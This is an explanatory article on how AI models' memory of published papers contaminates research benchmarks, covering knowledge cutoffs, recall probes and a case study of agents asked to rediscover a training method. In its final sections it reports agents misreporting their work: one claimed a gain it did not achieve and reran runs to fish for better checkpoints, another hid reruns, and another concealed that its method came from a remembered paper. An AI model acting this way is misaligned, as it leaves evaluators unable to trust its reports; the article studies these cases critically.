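# AI research benchmarks and models' memory of recent papers: what date-restricted literature search can and cannot fix

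## What a research benchmark assumes the model has not read

A research benchmark is a set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that measures how well an AI system does scientific research. The system is usually a research agent, which is a language model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as code, computers and search. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Many research benchmarks take their tasks from papers that human scientists have published. The paper behind a task is its target paper, and the score measures how close the agent came to what the paper's authors did or found.

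Benchmark builders use published findings because a new finding has no known answer to check against. Verifying one can take laboratory work or a large study with human experts, as Wang, Bai and colleagues explain in *FIRE-Bench* (2026), so benchmarks that let an agent write a whole paper tend to rely on another language model as the judge. A published finding has already been through peer review. Wang and colleagues give the agent only a research question from a machine learning paper and compare the agent's conclusion with the paper's, claim by claim. One task asks how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long input. The withheld answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle.

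A paper also supplies a human score. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) uses five papers that leading conferences singled out in 2025. It keeps each paper's datasets, evaluation scripts and the older methods used for comparison, but removes the paper's own method. The older methods' scores set a floor, and the paper's own score shows roughly what human experts reached. An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 beat the best older method in 1 of 15 runs, and in that run it also beat the paper's own score. *AIRS-Bench* (2026) draws its 20 tasks from the same kind of source.

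A paper good enough to serve as an answer key is public, and language models train on public text. If a model trained on the target paper, a high score may measure recall. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) rates this threat as most serious for benchmarks of reproduction and discovery, because published papers are so likely to be in the training data.

### Three kinds of test

Rediscovery tasks withhold a published method or finding and require the agent to reach or match it, usually by writing code and running experiments. ResearchGym and FIRE-Bench both work this way, as does InnovationEval, from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which is built around a single training method. An agent that already knows the method can start programming without having to come up with the idea.

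Other benchmarks test only whether a model can come up with the idea. They give it a paper's research question and background, ask for a hypothesis, and score that hypothesis against the paper's own. *ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines into a research question, a background survey, a main hypothesis and the "inspirations", meaning the earlier knowledge that the researchers combined with the background. For backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, the inspiration would be the chain rule from calculus. In one subtask, the model has to pick the real inspirations from 75 candidate papers. When OpenAI's GPT-4o could keep only three, it kept a given real inspiration 45.7% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that models can make connections that were not yet in the literature. This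 follows only if the model had not seen the paper, whose introduction often names the inspiration, so they used only papers from 2024 onwards.

A third kind of test has the model judge whether an idea is new. The right answer depends on the date, since an idea that was new in January may be common knowledge by December. A benchmark builder who takes an idea from a published paper knows that reviewers accepted it as new when the paper came out. A model later trained on the paper may label the idea old because it appeared in the training data, or rate it higher because the training data also covered the paper's success. Memory can therefore bias the judgment in either direction, while in the other two kinds of test it mostly raises the score.

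### Memory, cutoffs and contamination

Model memory is what a model can reproduce or use from its training without looking anything up. It is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can inspect those numbers to list the papers the model can recall. A model's training data contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff date. Training contamination means that the training data includes the target paper or text that reveals its content. Contamination does not guarantee memory, because a model may retain almost nothing of a paper it was trained on once. Evaluators therefore also use recall probes, which are separate questions that check whether a model can recall a given paper.

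Search-time contamination happens during the test, when the agent finds the answer or the target paper through a search tool. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, described it in Perplexity's search agents on three well-known sets of exam-style questions. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test with its answers from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades such finds by how much they reveal, from a web address that only names the benchmark, to material about the question's context, to the explicit answer. The answers to a research benchmark are already online because they are in the published target paper, whereas someone has to upload an exam's answers before an agent can find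 them.

### Why a stated cutoff is only approximate

The obvious defence against training contamination is to choose papers that appeared after the model's stated knowledge cutoff, but both that cutoff and a paper's date of appearance are uncertain.

Authors often post a preprint, a draft that has not yet passed peer review, months before the conference or journal version appears. A code repository, talk or blog post may present the main idea even earlier. ResearchGym's five papers belong to conferences held in 2025, but the earliest drafts among them went online in October 2024. A benchmark builder who treated the conference date as the date the work became public would have been wrong by about half a year for those drafts.

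Companies publish a model's knowledge cutoff to tell users when its answers become unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn against treating that date as a guarantee that the model knows nothing later. Anthropic gives two dates for each model. Its product page *Claude Fable 5.1*, which also lists other models, puts the "reliable knowledge cutoff" of Claude Haiku 4.5 at February 2025. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the same model trained on data up to July 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 may therefore have read a paper from April 2025, even though that is after its reliable cutoff.

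After pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers train the model further on selected text, worked examples and people's ratings of its answers. Paleka and colleagues note that a stated cutoff may cover only pretraining, while newer material enters in later stages. OpenAI states a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but its *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* allows for data collected as late as 6 August.

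*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measures how recent models' knowledge actually is. For each month, it has 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts that first became public that month, which models answer without tools. Accuracy is higher for older months, then declines and settles at a low level. The last column below gives the month in which it reaches that level.

| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Stated end of training data | Measured knowledge reaches its low level |
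|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | none found | June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | some data up to 6 August 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | none found | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

The two OpenAI models had information from after their stated cutoffs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, how far after is less certain than the table suggests, because its month ranged from March to June when Li and colleagues resampled the questions. The low level can also be higher than guessing would produce, so a model may retain isolated facts from later months. The questions test facts about markets and economies, which many outlets repeat. Training data that covers a month well could still lack a particular machine learning paper from that month, and the paper could also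 appear in data that barely covers the month.

A model's knowledge can also decline long before its stated cutoff date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news events and scored the answers from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The authors suspect that separate stages of training explain the pattern. Refusals make the scores harder to interpret, because developers may train a model to decline questions about recent events, and it then appears not to know things it has read. Asking a model for its cutoff is no more reliable. xAI's Grok-4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than both the company's date and the measured one.

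*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the "effective" cutoff for a particular source, such as Wikipedia. The two often differ widely, partly because new web crawls contain many old pages. A reported cutoff can therefore be too late as well as too early. Only a cutoff reported as too early is a problem for a benchmark, because the model may then have read the target paper.

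Paleka and colleagues offer one firm bound on what a model could have read in training, the model's release date, because developers rarely change a model's parameters after release. (They do sometimes add recent facts to the standing instructions that a product gives its model.) Under this bound, researchers can use a paper to test only models released before it, which excludes the newer models that people usually want to know about.

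### An example with three dates

Suppose a team posts a paper on 10 March 2026 describing a way to train language models on fewer examples. This date, P, is the target paper's first public date. The method builds on two preprints by other groups, posted on 15 January and 20 February, and on older work. A benchmark builder turns the paper into a rediscovery task and tests two models on it. The knowledge cutoff, K, is 31 December 2025 for Model A and 30 June 2026 for Model B. For now, we assume all these dates are exact.

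The builder can also give the agent date-restricted search, which returns only documents dated before a chosen day, called the search limit, S. The builder considers setting S to 1 March 2026 or 1 September 2026, or providing no search.

| Model | Search | Can the agent remember the target paper? | Can it look the paper up? | Can it read the work that led to the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (K before P) | S = 1 March, before P | No | No | Yes, including both preprints |
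| A (K before P) | S = 1 September, after P | No | Yes | Yes |
| A (K before P) | None | No | No | No; it has only its memory of work up to December |
| B (K after P) | S = 1 March, before P | Possibly | No | Yes, including both preprints |
| B (K after P) | S = 1 September, after P | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| B (K after P) | None | Possibly | No | No; it has only its memory, which may include both preprints |

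Model A with a search limit of 1 March is the setup a benchmark builder would want. The agent can read roughly the same literature as the human authors could, but has no access to their answer. Without the search tool, it would have no information about the two preprints, and if it failed, nobody could tell whether it was bad at research or just lacked papers the authors had. If the limit were in September instead, it could find the paper and copy the method.

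With Model B, a search limit of 1 March keeps the paper out of the search results, but the model may still produce the method from memory. Moving S from September back to March, or removing search altogether, changes the column for looking the paper up but not the column for remembering it.

Li and colleagues show that a model can recall many financial results without any documents. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol for companies' quarterly earnings per share, giving it only the company and the quarter and no web access. Its answers were close enough to count as correct in 87% of cases when the results had come out before its knowledge began to fade, and in 31% when they had come out after its knowledge reached the low level. The control, an older model given the same questions, accounts for only about nine points of that drop. A date filter on news or accounts could not have stopped the model from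 giving those figures.

The entries for Model B still have to read "possibly". Li and colleagues also gave models the company information that was public before the quarter began and asked them to forecast the same earnings. The size of the models' errors did not change detectably more than the control's did between the earlier and later results. Judging by the scores, a model can remember a fact and make little use of it in a related task. Whether a research agent draws on a paper it remembers therefore has to be tested for each kind of task.

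If Model A's later training stages included text up to the end of April 2026, four months past its stated cutoff, it would belong in Model B's rows, and a builder who trusted the stated date could not tell. The table shows the same four-month gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the team put its code online on 25 February, the idea became public that day, so an agent with a search limit of 1 March could find the method even though the paper itself stayed hidden. All of this assumes that the date filter works perfectly, and real filters do not.

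The gap between a model's training cutoff and a target paper can be smaller in practice than in the invented examples. In ResearchGym, GPT-5's stated cutoff was 30 September 2024, and both the earliest drafts of the target papers and the web search filter dated from October 2024. Garikaparthi and colleagues therefore also blocked 160 web addresses connected with the papers, including code repositories, conference proceedings and project pages. Blocking makes the papers harder to look up but doesn't affect what the model remembers from training, and the earliest drafts appeared a few weeks after the cutoff at most. There may have been no gap in Owen and Bye's test, because the target paper dates from January 2026 and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives the same month as the end of that model's training data.

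## How evaluators test whether a model remembers a paper

When dates don't settle whether a model trained on the target paper, as with ResearchGym and Owen and Bye's test, an evaluator can run a recall probe by questioning the model about the paper outside the benchmark and without a search tool. Correct answers then come from either training or good guesses, which are hard to tell apart. A probe gives a false alarm when a model that never read the paper seems to know it, and the evaluator may then discard a sound task. It gives a miss when the model did learn from the paper but its answers don't show it, and the evaluator then keeps a score that memory has raised.

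### Asking the model whether it knows the paper

The easiest test to run is a yes-or-no question. The evaluator shows the model a title, abstract or excerpt, asks whether it recognises the paper, and counts the yes answers. A model can answer yes even if it has no memory of the paper.

In an informal 2026 experiment, evaluators took four recent AI safety papers, removed every finding except the main one, and asked seven models to propose the missing follow-up experiments. Before scoring a model on a paper, they showed it the shortened text and asked whether it recognised the work or could recall any of the removed experiments. If it answered yes, they excluded that model from the results for that paper. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered yes for one of the papers.

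A reader pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 and the paper in December at the earliest, so the model could not have read it. The reader added that Sonnet 4.6 had a knowledge cutoff of May 2025, which makes its claim to recognise the paper very doubtful too. Claude Fable 5, a newer model that was more likely to have seen the paper, responded that it was unfamiliar with it. The experimenters accepted the correction and suggested that weaker, older models may be more prone to false recognition. The mistake affected the results because the experimenters had excluded Sonnet 4.6, which had proposed an average of 5.2 of the paper's nine missing experiments, slightly more than any other model.

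Evaluators can detect a false claim to remember a paper by asking the model about the paper's content. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes such a check on 180 papers. Claude Opus 4.7 said it recalled 14 of them. The researchers also asked for the size of each paper's main effect as Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual values). None of the recalled values came within 0.20 of the published one, although some guesses should be that close by chance.

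Self-report can also understate what a model remembers. A model trained to be cautious about claiming knowledge could deny knowing a paper that it can describe quite well when asked.

### Describing the paper from its title

A more informative test gives the model only the title and asks what the paper contains. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) ran a large audit of this kind. They wanted to measure how much help a model needs to arrive at a new paper's idea, so they needed papers their models had not read. They took the top paper from each day's edition of Daily Papers, a selection of new AI papers on Hugging Face.

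The audit has three steps. First, Claude Opus 5 writes a summary of the paper from its full source text, which the model under test is never given. The model under test then gets the title and describes the paper's research problem, method, technical approach and findings. Finally, GPT-5.6 Terra scores how well the description and summary agree in meaning, from 0 to 100, allowing for differences in wording and level of detail.

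A paper's title can reveal much of what the model has to describe. Many machine learning titles consist of an invented name, a colon and a short explanation, so Wen and colleagues keep only the text before the first colon. This would shorten their own title, *Priced Guidance: Can Language Models Generate Future Research Ideas?*, to *Priced Guidance*, which would give a model that had not read the paper little information about it. The method doesn't help with descriptive titles that have no colon. For example, anyone could write a fair general description of *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* from its title alone.

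Wen and colleagues first ran the audit with Claude Opus 5 on 849 papers dated from May 2023 to August 2026, with 15 to 25 papers per month. Scores were high through November 2025, when the monthly average was 87.9, and fell to an average of 52.6 in December. Opus 5 averaged 22.7 on papers from May to September 2026 that they later kept for their experiment.

December's average score is therefore about midway between those of the months the model remembered well and those of the months it apparently did not remember. If every remembered paper scored at November's average and every other paper at the summer's, the model would have remembered about 46% of December's papers. But a vague memory of nearly all of them could produce the same average.

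After seeing this drop, Wen and colleagues chose a score of 80 as the threshold for conspicuous recall. They exclude a paper if any tested model reaches that score on it. This left 40 papers from March and April 2026 for developing their method and 87 from May to September for the final test. The rule seems to have removed no papers from the final test, since they report starting with 87 candidates. The average scores on the papers they kept are as follows.

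| Model | 40 papers, March–April 2026 | 87 papers, May–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 22.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.8 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.1 | 27.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.9 | 13.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Opus 5's recall had already dropped by December 2025, so a score in the low twenties is probably about what it can get from a title and general knowledge of the field. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful because Li and colleagues' test of financial knowledge placed its knowledge cutoff between March and June 2026. If it remembered many of the spring papers, it should have scored clearly higher on them than on the summer ones, but it scored almost the same on both.

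GPT-6 Astra's score is harder to interpret. Its stated cutoff of 30 April 2026 covers the whole period of the 40 earlier papers, but it scored far below what other models achieved by guessing. It probably declined to describe papers it was unsure about. If so, an evaluator can't conclude from its low score that it was trained on fewer of these papers than the other models were.

A threshold of 80 also catches only papers that a model can describe almost completely. A model that remembered the method but none of the findings could score well below 80, and the paper would stay in the benchmark. That partial memory would give the model the answer in a test of whether it can come up with the method. The audit also doesn't quite match the main experiment, because the published scores are for Fable 5 and the experiment tested the later Fable 5.1.

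*IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller check. Its system proposes research ideas using only literature from before 1 January 2026, and the researchers compare these proposals with papers published after that date. To test whether the underlying models could already recall the later papers, they picked ten at random and asked each of five models to describe the contents. They provided only the titles, because the abstracts would have revealed the contents. In 50 answers, no model identified or described a paper as work it recognized.

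Ten papers per model is a small sample. A model that remembered one target paper in ten would still have about a 35% chance of recognising none of the ten (0.9 to the power of ten). One of the five models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came out in August 2025, before any of the target papers, so its ten answers could only be used to check for false alarms.

A specific detail can be better evidence that a model remembers a paper than a general resemblance to its contents. The reader who corrected the safety-paper experiment asked Fable 5 about the disputed paper and got reasonable statements that sounded like guesses. When the same reader asked about their own paper on whether models notice they are being tested, Fable 5 recalled that the model in that study wrote type hints (optional labels in program code) during tests but not in ordinary use, which nobody would guess from the title.

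### Naming the authors

Evaluators can also give a model the title and ask who wrote the paper, which is simple to score by counting the correct surnames. After the false alarm, the safety-paper experimenters tried this probe on all seven models. They asked four times for each paper and kept the best answer. No model named any of the six authors for the paper that Sonnet and Haiku had claimed to recognise.

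A model may be able to name most of a paper's authors without remembering the paper. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named four of the five authors on another paper, dated April 2026, months after the stated end of all three models' training. The paper concerned "conditional misalignment", in which a model trained on partly harmful examples behaves badly only when a prompt resembles them. Most of its authors had written a well-known paper in February 2025 on a closely related effect called emergent misalignment. A model trained on that earlier paper could have listed the same team based on the word "misalignment" in the new title. All three models missed the author who was new to the team, which fits this explanation.

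Common surnames also cause false alarms. Six of the seven models correctly named one author, Li, on a third paper, and three correctly named a Wang on the fourth. Keeping the best of four attempts makes such lucky guesses more likely.

Asking a model to name a paper's authors can also miss real memory, because the model may have learned the paper's method from a tutorial or code repository that never listed them. Even a correct author list is weak evidence of how much of the paper's content the model knows, which is what matters for a benchmark.

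### Continuing the abstract

If a model has memorised a paper's text, it may be able to reproduce part of it. Abstracts are sensible to test because many websites carry copies of them. Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) used this probe in *PaperScorer* while studying how well AI models can predict whether a conference accepted a paper. They were worried about GPT-5.5 because its knowledge cutoff of December 2025 falls after many of the decisions in their test became public.

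Evaluators gave the model a paper's title, asked it to produce the abstract, and compared the result with the real one using ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, and converts its length into a score between 0 and 1. If the longest series shared by two 200-word texts is 100 words, the score is 0.5. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.004 or less in every group of papers, and no paper reached 0.5.

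Two unrelated English abstracts usually share enough ordinary words, such as "we", "the" and "of", to score well above 0.004, so GPT-5.5 probably gave no abstract at all in most cases. That means it did not reproduce the text, but it gives little information about what the model would have written if it had tried. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) uses the same measure for a paper's background and its list of references.

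Word-for-word comparison also misses a model that remembers a paper's content in different words, the kind of memory that would help most with a research task. It can produce false alarms too, because papers share standard phrases and citations. To account for these, *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) measures how much overlap occurs by chance. Language models wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, some of which were probably in their training data. The researchers looked for runs of 8 and 13 words that each generated paper shared with the body of its source, ignoring any that also appeared in the abstract, and then compared the generated paper with a different real paper in the same way. The GPT models' papers shared almost no 13-word runs with their sources and none with the other papers. Some of the matches were titles or reference list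 entries, which appear in identical form in many papers.

### Recalling the acceptance decision

Konan and colleagues also asked GPT-5.5 directly whether it remembered the decisions. Their main sample was 200 papers, half accepted and half rejected, from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that makes both accepted and rejected papers public. Of these, 93 came from the 2025 conference and 107 from 2026. The researchers asked in five ways and recorded how often the model claimed to remember the decision and how often those claims were right.

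| What the model was given | 2025: claimed to remember | 2025: claims that were right | 2026: claimed to remember | 2026: claims that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 30% | 79% | 7% | 50% |
| Title and abstract | 22% | 65% | 4% | 75% |
| Title, abstract and a choice of answers | 33% | 65% | 0% | none |
| First sentence after the abstract | 52% | 54% | 25% | 48% |
| Wording that implied it could look the answer up | 44% | 51% | 25% | 48% |

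The model claimed to remember far more of the older decisions. In a second sample, drawn from preprints aimed at many conferences, the rate of such claims when the model saw only the title was 44% for 2024, 17% for 2025 and 23% for 2026. The drop after 2024 fits the model's cutoff, so the claims seem to reflect some real familiarity with the older papers.

The 2026 columns are useful because those conference decisions came after the stated cutoff. If that date is right, every claim to remember one is a false alarm, and the wording of the question strongly affects how many occur. Offering a choice of answers produced none, while implying that the model could look things up produced them for a quarter of the papers. Combining results from all the probes increases the number of false alarms. GPT-5.5 claimed to remember 47 of the 107 papers from 2026 under at least one of the five wordings, so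 dropping every paper that any probe flagged would needlessly exclude 44% of them.

GPT-5.5's claims to remember papers were also poor evidence that it knew whether they had been accepted. It answered "accept" for 65% of the conference papers it claimed to remember, which can produce a high score if most of those papers were accepted. Konan and colleagues therefore calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers. Always answering "accept" would score 50% on this measure, and GPT-5.5 scored 44%, no better than chance.

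Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a cutoff of January 2025, claimed to remember at most 4% of the conference decisions under any wording. Its sample was smaller, at 50 papers, but the difference from GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate is large. Models evidently vary in how readily they claim to remember something, so it is risky to compare their claim rates as if they measured memory alone.

Konan and colleagues then checked whether recognizing a paper affected GPT-5.5's predictions. When the model read the conference papers and predicted the decisions, it was right for 58% of those it had claimed to remember and 65% of the others. For the preprints, the figures were 67% and 66%. Chance could easily produce either difference, and Konan and colleagues conclude that memory does not explain the model's accuracy.

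This is a better test than a recall probe alone because it measures the score that memory would distort. But it still groups papers by the model's self-reported memory, and so many of those reports are false alarms that a real effect of memory would look smaller than it is. For the 2025 conference, where genuine memory was possible, the comparison group also had only 18 papers.

### Comparing with a model that cannot have read the paper

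In the discussion of the safety-paper experiment, the reader who had spotted the false alarm proposed a test that addresses several of these errors. An evaluator gives a model the paper's title and author list and asks for as many details of the paper as possible, then asks the same of a model trained before the paper existed. The older model can only guess, so its answer shows how much a model can get right from the title and authors alone.

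In a hypothetical example, a benchmark builder wants to test whether a model released in September 2026 remembers two papers, X and Y, from spring 2026. The baseline is a model released in November 2025. Both models describe the papers, and a judge scores the descriptions from 0 to 100. The builder also has both models describe 50 papers from October 2026, which neither can have read.

| Paper | Tested model | Older model | Difference |
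|---|---|---|---|
| X, with a descriptive title | 82 | 76 | 6 |
| Y, with an uninformative title | 64 | 12 | 52 |
| Average of 50 papers newer than both models | 38 | 26 | 12 |

Under a fixed threshold of 80, the builder would exclude X and keep Y. The older model's baseline scores suggest doing the opposite. It scored 76 on X without having read it, so most of that paper can be guessed from its title and authors, and the tested model's 82 is unremarkable. Very little of Y can be guessed that way, yet the tested model still described much of it.

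Some of the 52-point difference on Y may come from the tested model being better at guessing. Neither model can remember the papers in the last row, but the tested model still leads by 12 points there, so 12 points is an estimate of that advantage. Subtracting it from 52 leaves 40 points on Y that better guessing does not explain. The same subtraction gives minus 6 for X, so there is no sign of memory. A careful builder would repeat the questions several times, because answers about a single paper can vary a good deal.

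The older model has to have been released before the paper first became public, since a stated knowledge cutoff may be earlier than the real one. It also has to guess when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-6 Astra, with averages of 1.5 and 2.5, would make a poor baseline, because almost any model that guessed would appear to remember the paper by comparison.

Even a good baseline can't fully separate memory of Paper Y from knowledge of the work that led up to it. The tested model may have read that earlier work, such as preprints from January and February 2026, which would help it guess what Paper Y did next. The older model didn't have that help. Part of the remaining 40 points could therefore come from knowing the recent literature, as a good researcher should, rather than from remembering Paper Y.

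### Knowing a method without knowing its source

These probes all start with something that identifies the paper, such as its title or a passage from it, whereas a benchmark task starts with a research problem. A model that cannot produce the paper's method when given the title may still produce it when given the problem.

The previous section imagined a March 2026 paper on training language models with fewer examples. By June, other teams might have explained its method in tutorials and copied its code into their own projects, perhaps under another name. A model trained on that material, but hardly at all on the paper itself, could fail every probe described here because it could not give the title or authors or reproduce the abstract. But if a benchmark task were to train a language model with fewer examples, the model might write the paper's method almost immediately, because its training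 data contained that code as a solution to that problem.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their check of the models behind IdeaScientist. They write that asking about titles cannot detect "latent, paraphrased, or method-level memory" and so cannot rule out contamination. The same problem can arise in economics. In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) describe the setting of a published study and ask models what effect the study found, for example whether a rise in the minimum wage increased or reduced employment. A model that had learned the result from a textbook could answer correctly without being able to name the study.

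## Memory in tasks that ask an agent to reinvent a published method

A recall probe can miss a method that a model remembers well enough to use. In a rediscovery task, though, evaluators can search the agent's code, commands and, often, written reasoning for signs that it started from a remembered method. Owen and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, found such signs in their test, InnovationEval. They ran the task with models that apparently had no memory of the target paper, models that remembered it, and a model that had its text. Comparing these runs helps separate the ability to come up with the method from the ability to make it work.

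### The method the agents had to find

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced the target method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful answers more likely.

A common method of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If one of four attempts passes and scores 1 while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt gets an adjustment of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The same adjustment applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt, including the correct parts of a failed program. If all four attempts fail, every adjustment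 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

SDPO uses the reasons for a failure. When a program crashes, the test environment often reports why, for example that line 73 divided by zero. SDPO adds this report to the model's input, or a correct answer if another attempt has produced one. The model then calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer. Hübotter and colleagues call the model in this role the "self-teacher", and the model that wrote the answer without this help the "student".

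In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. Its code included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." Given that feedback, the model assigned lower probability to the few tokens responsible for the mistake and about the same probability to the rest of its code.

The adjustment for each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the self-teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the self-teacher gives it 0.2, the adjustment is log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4, and training makes the token less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, the adjustment is zero. Each update holds the self-teacher's probabilities fixed, because otherwise they could drift towards the student's and stop reflecting the feedback.

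Researchers already knew how to train a student model on a stronger model's token-by-token probabilities. An agent had to rediscover that the student itself can take the stronger model's place once it is given the feedback.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO against an improved version of GRPO. On competitive programming problems, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO scored higher on biology with both of the models they trained.

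### Models that apparently had not read the paper

Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) and asked for a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. The agents had to come up with ideas, program them, run and analyse the experiments, and decide when to stop. This was a generous budget. One of Hübotter and colleagues' training runs on science questions took about six hours on four processors, or 24 GPU-hours, so 3,000 GPU-hours would be enough for roughly 125 runs of that size on similar hardware.

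The agents worked in a sandbox without internet access. This ruled out search-time contamination, but it also prevented the agents from looking up the recent literature that Hübotter and colleagues had built on.

Owen and Bye describe SDPO as new to both Sol and Fable 5, but the stated dates don't establish this, since neither model's training data clearly ends before the paper appeared in January 2026. Release dates don't help either, since METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June, about five months after the paper. The models' behaviour is better evidence, because the newer models in the test showed that they knew details of SDPO, whereas Sol and Fable 5 did not. Any memory of the paper would most likely have raised their scores, so the low results below would still be fair evidence of how far the two models were from inventing something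 comparable.

Sol improved on the existing technique, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Owen and Bye report that, on a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the same starting point. But Sol's method made training much slower, so comparing scores after the same number of training steps would overstate its gain. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from outside the task's scope, Sol's share fell to 15%. Adjusting for time affects SDPO little, because rereading an existing answer is much faster than generating a new one.

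Fable 5's technique produced no improvement, although the agent claimed one in its write-up. Both Fable 5 and Sol had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. Fable 5 said it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved partway through training). It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

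This practice can produce an apparent gain as large as Sol's real one. On the programming problems in the SDPO paper, GRPO and SDPO were 7.6 points apart, and 15% of that is about 1.1 points. If a useless method's score varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs would on average be about 1.2 points above the method's true level. Hübotter and colleagues also report the highest accuracy reached during training on their science and tool tasks, but they do the same for GRPO, so both methods benefit.

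### Models that remembered the method

While Owen and Bye were finishing their write-up, OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Both models had more recent training data, which probably included the SDPO paper, and both recalled details of it.

Astra scored higher than any other model that worked without the paper's text. It derived its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO, but its write-up didn't name SDPO or any other earlier work as the basis. The clearest evidence that Astra remembered SDPO is a command in which it searched the starting code for "SDPO". An agent that had reached the idea independently would have had no reason to search for that abbreviation. Owen and Bye conclude that memory accounts for most of Astra's score.

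The search is very strong evidence that Astra knew the method, but weaker evidence of how much that knowledge raised its score. Astra is newer than Sol and may also be better at running experiments. To measure the effect of memory alone, an evaluator would need a version of Astra trained on everything except SDPO, which nobody outside OpenAI could produce.

Astra may have learned SDPO from later papers rather than the original. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026), from April, explains SDPO and combines it with GRPO, using GRPO for correct answers and SDPO for incorrect ones. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), from May, also explains SDPO and its formula. Some of Astra's training data may be as recent as August, so the model could have read both. Removing the target paper from a training set would leave these explanations in place.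 Follow-up papers can also contain improvements that the target paper lacks, which makes the published score a less reliable ceiling for an agent that remembers them.

A low score on a recall probe is weak evidence that a model has no useful memory, as Astra's behaviour also shows. In Wen, Ma and Liang's audit of papers from March 2026 onwards, Astra scored far below every other model. An evaluator who relied on that kind of score would have expected Astra to know very little about recent papers, but Astra built its solution from the SDPO paper. The two results don't contradict each other, because the SDPO paper is slightly older and may not have been in the audit.

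Fable 5.1 also remembered SDPO and tried to implement it, but dropped it after several experiments gave poor results. It then presented a different change as its main new idea, though this contributed little to its score.

The failure may have occurred because knowing the central idea of SDPO is not enough to make it work well. Hübotter and colleagues report that two further changes made training significantly more stable. One was to keep the self-teacher from changing too quickly, for instance by averaging the model's parameters over recent training steps. The other was to measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ with a symmetric measure instead of the usual one-directional one. A model that remembered the self-teacher but not these details could easily get poor early results and decide that the method doesn't work.

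### Separating the idea from its execution

Owen and Bye also ran the task with Fable 5 after giving it the text of the SDPO paper, and it still did not match the original result.

| Condition | Model | What it had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | GPT-5.6 Sol | Apparently no knowledge of SDPO | 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a generous reading |
| Unseen | Claude Fable 5 | Apparently no knowledge of SDPO | No gain |
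| Remembered | GPT-6 Astra | Memory of SDPO, used as the basis of its method | Best score without the paper's text, but below SDPO |
| Remembered | Claude Fable 5.1 | Memory of SDPO, used in an attempt it abandoned | Below SDPO |
| Supplied | Claude Fable 5 | The text of the paper | Below SDPO |

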